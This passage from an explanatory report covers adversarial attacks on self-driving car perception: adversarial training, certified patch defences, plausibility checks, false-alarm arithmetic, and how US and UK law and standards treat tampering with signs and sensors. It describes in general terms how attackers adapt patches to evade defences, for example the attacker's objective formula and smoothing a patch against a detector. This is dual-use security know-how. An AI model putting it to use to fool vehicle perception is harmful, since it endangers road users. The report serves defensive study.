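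The protection weakens outside S. Suppose training has halved the mean absolute weight of the earlier 1,000-input linear classifier to 0.25. An unaltered stop sign gives a total of +3, and any total above zero means "stop". If an attacker changes every input by 0.01, the total shifts by at most 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the classifier still answers "stop". If each change is 0.02, the shift can reach 5, which is enough to change the answer. A sticker that covers only 20 inputs but can change each of them by 1 can also shift the total by 20 × 0.25 = 5. Training against changes of 0.01 did not prepare the classifier for either of these attacks. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out that adversarial training has to assume the kind and size of the change in advance.

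Recent results on driving perception are encouraging but incomplete. Lyu and colleagues, whose printed camouflage hid a full-size Audi from multi-camera detectors, also retrained detectors on 500 simulated scenes with the camouflaged car in them. The table gives the average precision for three sizes of one detector, where 1 would be perfect:

| Detector | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining |
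|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer, small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer, tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |

The largest version recovered almost completely, but the small one regained less than half of what it had lost and the tiny one about a quarter. These figures probably overstate the benefit of retraining, because the researchers tested the retrained detectors on the same camouflage, whereas the formula above requires new camouflage computed against each retrained detector. They also give no scores for normally painted cars after retraining, so any loss of accuracy on those cars is unknown. Another model, which marks vehicles on an overhead view, scored higher on camouflaged cars after retraining (0.614) than it had on normal ones before (0.509), so part of the gain may come from extra training on simulator images.

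Filtering the images takes less effort than retraining, but it didn't work. Heavy JPEG compression made the attack more effective, lowering the base detector's score for camouflaged cars from 0.191 to 0.113 while leaving its score for normal cars at 0.620.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested how well training carries over to unfamiliar patches. They compared 11 defences for detectors that look for pedestrians in still images, and retrained three of them on a broad collection of patches. After retraining, Ad-YOLO, which uses adversarial training to recognise patches, had an average precision of 71 to 79 out of 100 on the kinds of patch in the collection, but only 22 and 38 on two kinds left out of it. Another retrained defence, SAC, scored 71 and 64 on those two kinds, up from 4 and 34 before retraining. Training on varied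 patches can therefore help against new kinds, but engineers can't assume that it will.

### Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof. PatchCleanser, an influential early example, assumes that the attacker can place one square patch anywhere in the picture, with any content and up to a stated size. It blanks out part of the picture with a mask, runs the classifier, and repeats with the mask in other positions. The masks are large enough that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

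The system then decides as follows:

1. If the classifier gives the same answer under every mask, the system accepts it.
2. If the answers differ, the system takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. It accepts a minority answer that stays the same throughout.
3. If no minority answer passes that test, the system accepts the majority answer.

To certify an unaltered picture whose label they know, engineers run the classifier on it with every pair of masks applied. If the classifier is right every time, no patch within the limit can change the system's answer.

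Suppose a picture of a stop sign passes the check, and an attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier answer "speed limit" under most masks. One mask, M, hides the patch. With M in place, the altered picture is identical to the original under the same mask, so the classifier answers "stop", and it still does whatever second mask the system adds. A false answer always fails the second round, because one of the added masks is M, which hides the patch and changes the answer back to "stop". The system therefore accepts "stop" even when it is the minority answer.

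Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For patches covering 2% of the picture, they could certify 62.1% accuracy, meaning that accuracy can't fall below that level whatever the attacker puts in the patch.

### When the mask hides the digits

Traffic signs are harder to certify than ordinary photographs, because a single mask may hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures, and with the first network it certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

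They then trained the networks on pictures already covered by pairs of masks, which raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the better network read 93.7% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained network without the defence. That is one error in 16 signs instead of one in 125, a large loss of accuracy for a car that will rarely meet an altered sign. Against patches computed to fool the undefended network, the defended one was right 85.7% of the time. An attacker who took the defence into account might lower that figure, but not below 60%. The researchers added all the patches digitally and trained each network only once.

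Masking can't recover information that appears only under the mask. In McAfee's test, the strip of tape was on the digit 3, and with that digit masked, the rest of the sign doesn't show whether the limit is 35 or 85.

The defence also takes time. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations to try, counting single masks. An unaltered sign usually needs only 36 runs, because the answers agree. If the system had to try all 666 one after another, at a thousandth of a second each, a car at 30 mph would travel about 9 metres before the system had an answer.

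*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Its reported certified accuracy is up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. The masks overlap so that exactly k of them hide the patch, and when the answers differ, the system looks for one that appears exactly k times. An attacker could try to make a false answer appear k times as well. PatchCleanser uses its second round to rule out that kind of trick, so CertMask's proof deserves an independent check.

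### What a certificate leaves out

PatchCleanser's certificate describes a test collection, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim to guarantee any individual picture that a system meets in use. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why a car couldn't simply run the same check on the road. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the mask that hides it changes the answer back, so the answers disagree and the picture fails the check. MRCert applies up to four masks at a time and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. It achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on such pictures from ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, where the earlier method *PatchCURE* (2023) failed completely. That figure is lower than PatchCleanser's but more relevant to a car, which needs to know whether it can trust its reading of the sign ahead.

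These methods give one label to a whole picture, but a car has to find many objects in it. *DetectorGuard* (2021) and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended certification to object detectors, for patches that hide objects. When Zheng and colleagues put one such patch in each scene, the two defences raised a common detector's average precision for pedestrians from 32 to about 69. The best uncertified defences reached 87. The certified methods also need a limit on the number and size of the patches, and the computation ObjectSeeker requires grows exponentially with the number of patches.

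None of these methods certifies what a car tracks through a video. If the car stores the signs it detects, a guarantee for a single frame could be enough against a hiding attack. But the car would also store a false sign, so a guarantee against false signs would have to hold in every frame. These two detectors address only hiding attacks.

The size limit excludes larger attacks, such as a camouflage pattern over a whole car. A mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the car.

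### Checks against geometry, time and the map

A car can also check whether a detected object behaves like a real one. It can compare data from different sensors, or use the four small networks that Nassi and colleagues trained to catch projected images. Some checks need only one camera and the car's own movement.

Suppose a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, so an object's width in the image is 1,000 times its real width divided by its distance. A stop sign appears 15 pixels wide, and after the car has driven 10 metres, it appears 20 pixels wide. If the sign was at distance z to begin with, then

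15 × z = 20 × (z − 10)

so z is 40 metres and the real width is 15 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.6 metres, which is plausible for a road sign. If the image had grown only to 16 pixels, z would be 160 metres and the width 2.4 metres. No ordinary stop sign is that big, but a picture of one on a billboard could be.

The check has limits. If the camera measured 17 pixels instead of 16, the estimated width would drop from 2.4 to about 1.3 metres, so the car would need many frames to be confident. A poster printed at the size of a real sign would pass the check. The check also takes time, because a car at 30 mph needs three-quarters of a second to drive 10 metres.

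Checks over time involve a similar compromise. A rule that ignores anything visible for less than half a second would reject a stop sign flashed on a billboard for an eighth of a second. It would also delay braking for a child who runs out from behind a van, and at 30 mph the car covers nearly 7 metres in half a second. Attackers can also evade such checks. Ju and colleagues made their false vehicle movement grow smoothly from frame to frame so that tracking software would accept it.

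A map helps more against hidden signs than against false ones. Suppose that of every 1,000 stop signs missing from the map, road crews put up 999 and pranksters put up one. A car that ignored unmapped signs would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

None of these checks helps a planner whose safety buffers are too wide, because the boxes that stop it are real.

### Disturbed cameras in a simulated drive

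In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how disturbed camera images affect a whole drive, then built a detector for the disturbances. They ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator on two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which also use other sensors, but altered only the camera images. They added blur, which an attacker can cause by using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and faint digital patterns that make detectors report ghost objects. The digital patterns require access to the image data, so they count as intrusion.

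The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 on a 1.1-kilometre route in heavy traffic. With blur in every frame, it scored 0.13, after 11 collisions and three red lights. Blur in one frame out of eleven, or about twice a second, still led to two collisions and a score of 36.

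Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its separate safety controller. But the controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop needlessly, and with no attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route. In three attacked runs, it scored a perfect 100. Attacks are unlikely to improve a car's driving, so scores evidently vary a lot from run to run, and the researchers appear to have made one run per setting. The collapse under continuous blur is convincing, but smaller differences between attacks may be due to chance.

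The AD² detector compares the overlapping views of three cameras with one another and with the previous set of images. Each check takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 undisturbed ones. By the same rule of thumb as for the phantom detector, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds on average if errors were independent.

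AD² was also trained on the same three disturbances used in the test, though on a different route. Two other methods, which looked for anything abnormal without being trained on the attacks, detected the blur but none of the ghost patterns. Moved cones or a printed poster would look consistent from every camera and in every frame, so AD² would probably miss them.

### Attackers who know the defence

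Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. This is a weak assumption for a product on sale, since an attacker can buy the car and study it. An adaptive attack includes the defence in its calculation. Instead of maximising only the recogniser's error, it maximises

error of the recogniser − λ × suspicion shown by the defence

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. For example, one defence that Zheng and colleagues tested looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths them out. An attacker can get round it by adding a penalty for abrupt changes, which produces a smoother patch.

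Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC failed easily, but PAD remained fairly strong. They attribute PAD's strength to its complexity, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to change a patch. That strength may not last. They cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who warn in the title that hiding this information gives "a false sense of security". PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, and in physical tests it tended to mistake people for patches, an error that on a car could remove a pedestrian from the image.

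Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on AD² would need extremely precise sound waves or interference, which would be hard to produce outdoors. This is reasonable for two of their three attacks, but not for the ghost patterns, because someone who can alter the image data can make changes as precise as they like.

Within its stated limits, a certificate holds even if attackers adapt to the defence, because the proof allows for an attacker who knows everything about it. For other defences, the success rate against old attacks is at best an upper estimate of the protection.

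### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose one scene in a million is manipulated, and a detector catches 99% of manipulated scenes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal ones. In a million scenes, it will on average give

1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms

999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

When the alarm goes off, the chance that someone has manipulated the scene is therefore about 0.1%. Catching 100% of manipulated scenes instead of 99% would hardly change this. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be real. The rate of manipulation is invented, but even at one scene in 10,000 there would be ten false alarms for each true one.

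Suppose the car stops at every alarm and each scene lasts ten seconds. One car would stop needlessly about once every 2.8 hours of driving. Each hour, a fleet of 2,500 cars on the road would make about 900 needless stops and encounter about one manipulated scene. If a remote agent took one minute to clear each stop, the false alarms would keep 15 agents constantly busy. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of roughly that size.

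Stopping at every alarm makes sense only if missing one manipulated scene is more than about 1,000 times as harmful as one needless stop. Missing a manipulation that hides a pedestrian could be that harmful, but missing a false speed limit is unlikely to be. A needless stop on a motorway can also cause a crash.

The policy also makes it easier to block a street, because an attacker only has to set off the alarm rather than fool the car's recogniser. Xiang and colleagues make a similar objection to defences that only detect patches. An attacker can keep such a defence permanently on alert, and a driverless car has nobody to take over.

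It would be better for the car to match its response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing down slightly is much less disruptive than stopping, and gives the car time for a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, only about one false alarm per million scenes would pass both, so roughly half of the confirmed alarms would be real. In practice, low sun might well cause false alarms in both checks, in which case their errors would not be independent.

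A fleet operator can also compare alarms by location. If five cars pass the same sign and three raise an alarm, independent false alarms would produce that result only about once in 100 million times. But cars running the same software may all raise the same false alarm at an unusual billboard, so a person would still have to look at the images before treating the cluster as an attack.

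## How law, standards and investigators treat deception of the sensors

Someone who alters a road sign can make self-driving cars misbehave without breaking into any of them. Laws against hacking deal mainly with breaking in, so it is unclear whether they cover altering a sign. Ordinary traffic law covers it much better, at least where somebody could get hurt.

### A law about access

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines that question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Three of the five researchers had worked on stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

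The Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Its other relevant prohibition is on knowingly causing "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Courts have interpreted "protected computer" broadly enough to include mobile phones, so a self-driving car would almost certainly count.

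Someone who puts stickers on a sign never gains access to the car, so a case against them depends on the second prohibition. Calo and colleagues imagine that the founder of a driverless car company learns from an engineer how to make cars speed up at stop signs. He takes his own fleet off the road and defaces the stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign, and someone is injured.

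The argument for applying the Act is that the founder used the sign to send the car false information and endangered the public. Courts tend to interpret the Act broadly when public safety is at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court treated a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system as a transmission. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) also argues that feeding a car altered inputs could count as transmitting code that damages it.

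The argument against treating this as hacking is that the founder didn't bypass any security measure. A camera is supposed to take in whatever is in front of it. Calo and colleagues compare this with *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found he could make a poker machine register a win by pressing its buttons in a certain order. The court refused to treat this as hacking because he hadn't bypassed any protection.

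Calo and colleagues don't choose between the two readings. The first seems more convincing for a roadside laser aimed at a LiDAR than for tape on a sign, because the laser attacker sends a signal to the sensor, much as in *Mitra*, while the tape only reflects daylight.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted that the Supreme Court would interpret the Act narrowly, and the Court did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The ruling concerned the first prohibition, so it doesn't settle whether a sign can be a damaging transmission.

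### A sign, a cone and a shirt

An interpretation broad enough to cover the sign could also cover harmless conduct. Calo and colleagues give the example of make-up that stops facial recognition from identifying the wearer. Like the stickers, it changes how something looks in order to mislead a trained model. Physical harm doesn't reliably separate the two cases, since a tricked car may hurt nobody and a shoplifter could wear the make-up to steal. The Act also punishes attempts, which raises the odd question of whether defacing a stop sign is an attempted attack on every passing car, including those with human drivers.

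The same difficulty arises with the traffic cones that San Francisco protesters put on robotaxis' bonnets to immobilise the cars. A cone works much like a denial-of-service attack, and one court has held that swarms of calls and emails damaged a business by reducing its ability to use its systems. But a cone is even less of a "command" to the car than the stickers are. The Act also generally requires at least $5,000 of damage, or some other serious result such as a threat to public safety. If each stop cost the company $200, it would take 25 stops to reach $5,000.

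Suppose a pedestrian wears a shirt with "STOP" printed in large letters. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, printed words changed the driving commands of vision-language models, so the shirt might conceivably halt a car that uses one. A wearer who doesn't know this has no intent to cause damage. But if the wearer has read the research and hopes to stop a car, he is transmitting information in the same sense as the founder with his stickers, though few people would call that hacking.

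Traffic law separates these cases more sensibly because it regulates what people may do to the road. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids attaching any material to an official traffic sign without lawful authority, whether or not it fools anybody. Section 21465 forbids displaying an unofficial sign in view of a highway if it imitates an official one or is meant to direct traffic, which should cover many posters designed to pass for stop signs. Neither section covers the cone, although the state's ban on tampering with vehicles might.

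### Causing danger on British roads

England and Wales have had a broader offence since 1992. Under section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, it is a crime to intentionally put something on or over a road, interfere with a vehicle, or interfere directly or indirectly with traffic equipment, if it would be obvious to a reasonable person that doing so was dangerous. The offence applies only if the person has no lawful authority or reasonable cause, but it does not require intent to hurt anyone. "Traffic equipment" includes signs, barriers and anything else a highway authority has lawfully placed on or near the road, so moving a road crew's cones could be an offence.

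In judging what would have been obvious, the court must also consider any circumstances that the accused knew about. A small strip of tape may not look dangerous to a passer-by, so a child who stuck it on a sign for fun might not be guilty, but someone who had tested the tape and knew that cars would read 35 as 85 could be.

The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the interference caused a crash. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D*, someone had placed a sign on the carriageway, and a car ended up against a tree some distance beyond it. Tyre marks suggested that the driver had swerved sharply, but the judge held that the offence didn't require proof that the sign was the cause. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2006), a case summary for criminal lawyers, the test is whether a reasonable bystander, motorist or not, would see an obvious danger.

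The offence may not cover a false stop sign on a private wall beside the road, because the sign is not on or over the road and putting it up doesn't alter any traffic equipment. Prosecutors would have to argue that the sign interferes with a vehicle, which again raises the American question of whether showing something to a camera is enough. The offence may also not cover boxes that stop a car on a quiet street if they are a nuisance but not dangerous, though the separate offence of obstructing the highway might then apply.

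| Act | US hacking law | California traffic law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | Disputed | Offence | Offence if obviously dangerous |
| Cone on a robotaxi's bonnet | Disputed, and the damage may be too small | Possibly tampering | Offence if obviously dangerous, otherwise perhaps obstruction |
| Slogan on a shirt | Unlikely, but the same argument could reach it | Only if it imitates a sign or directs traffic | Unlikely, unless the wearer knows it is dangerous |

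### What the law commissions proposed and Parliament enacted

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), Britain's two official law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, found that most conceivable forms of interference with self-driving cars were already criminal, according to the Scottish Law Commission's summary. Their examples ranged from computer hacking to standing in front of a car or spray-painting its sensors. They therefore recommended fairly small changes, and Parliament adopted versions of two relevant ones in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

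The first concerns tampering. Tampering with a vehicle's brakes or other "mechanism" was already an offence, but it was not completely clear whether "mechanism" included sensors and software. The Act extends the word to equipment in or on the vehicle that lets or helps something other than a person inside control it, and to the software in that equipment. This should cover painting over a camera that the car uses to steer. It doesn't cover altering a road sign, because the sign is not part of the vehicle.

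The second is section 22B, a more serious version of section 22A with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The commissions proposed it for interference that results in an automated vehicle causing death or serious injury. Parliament narrowed it, so the interference must cause an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and that infraction must cause the death or injury. If a projected image of a pedestrian makes a car brake and a lorry hits it from behind, prosecutors would first have to prove that the needless braking was an infraction. Section 22A could still apply, as could manslaughter if somebody died. Neither section extends to Scotland, which uses its general offence of culpable and reckless conduct.

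Section 22B also makes the sentence depend partly on luck. Two people could put identical tape on two signs, and only one might cause a death. Mobileye and the British self-driving company Five AI made the same objection to a similar proposal about companies that conceal safety information. The commissions replied that people naturally care about consequences, and that a trial should acknowledge a death instead of leaving it to sentencing.

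By 2026 only part of this was in force. The tampering change took effect on 1 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. In May, the official text still marked section 54, which creates 22B, as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Part 1, which sets up vehicle authorisation, had the same status in June. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Until a car has been authorised, 22B cannot apply, and 22A is the main protection.

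### Researchers and manufacturers

Criminal law also affects the people who look for these weaknesses. The American hacking law has no exception for research, and Calo and colleagues worry that a broad reading would discourage outsiders from testing real systems. In May 2022 the Justice Department reduced this risk by telling prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes. But a department can withdraw a policy more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

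A narrow reading of the law may give manufacturers too little reason to protect their cars. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies with inadequate security, but a company could argue that a car fooled by tape has a perception problem, not a security problem. Calo and colleagues suggest that the agency treat poor resistance to known tricks as an unfair practice in its own right, which would avoid stretching the definition of hacking.

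Britain's 2024 Act instead makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. If a company knew that a strip of tape made its cars speed and hid this from the regulator, it could be liable whether or not the tape counted as hacking. This liability depends on the company having found the problem, so it may give companies little reason to look for one.

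### Where the standards put a manipulated scene

Engineering standards similarly separate cybersecurity from other safety risks. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how manufacturers should manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of approval in countries that apply it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise during operation without a malfunction, and ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

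If the wind moves a row of cones and a car misreads them, the problem clearly falls under ISO 21448. If a person moves the cones to the same positions to deceive the car, the sensor readings and the car's mistake may be identical, but the cause is now an attack, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 defines threats mainly as ways to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something in the vehicle, but the camera has recorded the cones accurately. The teams applying the two standards could each reasonably assume that the other was dealing with the problem.

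Some of the example threats in Regulation 155 go beyond intrusion, including false satellite positioning messages and a magnet used to falsify a gearbox sensor's reading. A laser that creates false LiDAR points fits easily among these. An altered road sign is a less obvious fit, because most of the list concerns communications, software updates, data and code.

The choice of standard affects how engineers estimate the risk. For accidental hazards, they can estimate how often a scene occurs. Suppose cones end up in a misleading arrangement once in 10 million miles, and one such encounter in 100 causes a crash. That is one crash in a billion miles, which a manufacturer might accept. For attacks, engineers following ISO/SAE 21434 consider feasibility, including the time, expertise and equipment required. Moving cones takes a minute and no expertise, and someone who knows the arrangement can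 repeat it every night. The mileage figure would badly understate that risk, so a manufacturer should assess the scene both as an accidental hazard and as an attack.

Newer rules may make the classification less important. The new United Nations rules hold a car to the standard of a competent human driver, who would rarely accept an 85 mph limit on a suburban street, regardless of who had put tape on the sign. Britain consulted until 9 September 2026 on safety principles that include cyber resilience and explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The principles will help determine what a vehicle must achieve before authorisation.

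### Telling deception from ordinary error

Suppose a car speeds up after passing a 35 mph sign with tape on it. The car's list of detected objects might contain only "speed limit 85", which doesn't show whether the cause was tape, glare or a weakness in the recogniser. An ordinary crash recorder stores even less, mainly a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data. An investigator needs three further kinds of evidence.

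1. **Raw sensor recordings** show what reached the car before its software interpreted it. They matter most for projected images and lasers, which leave nothing behind. An image shown for an eighth of a second appears in about four frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. If the company saves only one frame a second, it has about a one in eight chance of keeping any trace.
2. **The physical object** shows whether someone changed it, and how. Investigators should photograph and keep the sign before a road crew cleans it. Recordings from other cars that passed earlier could show when the tape appeared.
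3. **A replay test** shows whether the change caused the error. Engineers run the recording through the exact software version the car was using, then remove the tape from the images and run it again. If the reading changes from 85 to 35, the tape was the cause. Showing how the car would have driven afterwards requires a closed-loop simulation.

Engineers can also test randomly placed strips of the same size. If almost none of them cause the error, the real tape's position looks less like chance. This is limited evidence of an attack, though, because harmless markings may be far more common than deliberate ones. Suppose a computed pattern fools the car 90% of the time and ordinary graffiti 2% of the time, but 1,000 signs have graffiti for every one with a computed pattern. If cars pass all the signs equally often, graffiti will cause about 22 errors for each one caused by an attack.

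To establish intent, investigators need evidence about a person, such as camera footage, messages or a record of earlier tests, because a replay can't show it. Under section 22A, evidence that the accused had tested the pattern would also help show that they knew of the danger.

The manufacturer usually holds the recordings and the software, and it may prefer to blame a vandal instead of its own recogniser, or to avoid publicising a trick that works. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors with powers over people, premises and road traffic, along with rules on physical evidence. An independent inspector who could obtain both the sign and the recordings would be much better placed to establish what happened than a police officer who found only the sign.

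### The record of malicious cases

In the San Francisco cone protests, a documented case, people deliberately disabled driverless cars on public roads without hacking them. The stoppages were easy to attribute to the protesters because they publicised what they were doing and left the cones on the cars. Researchers carried out the sticker, road-patch, projection and laser attacks described in earlier sections, and in 2018 Calo and colleagues described most attacks of this kind as academic demonstrations. In its recall reports, Waymo attributes the errors to its own software.

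This record can't show how often malicious deception happens. If someone peels a sticker off a sign after a car has misread it, the company may log the event as an ordinary perception error. A car that stops for two boxes may not generate a report, and even a careful investigator might not be able to tell whether someone put the boxes there to stop it.
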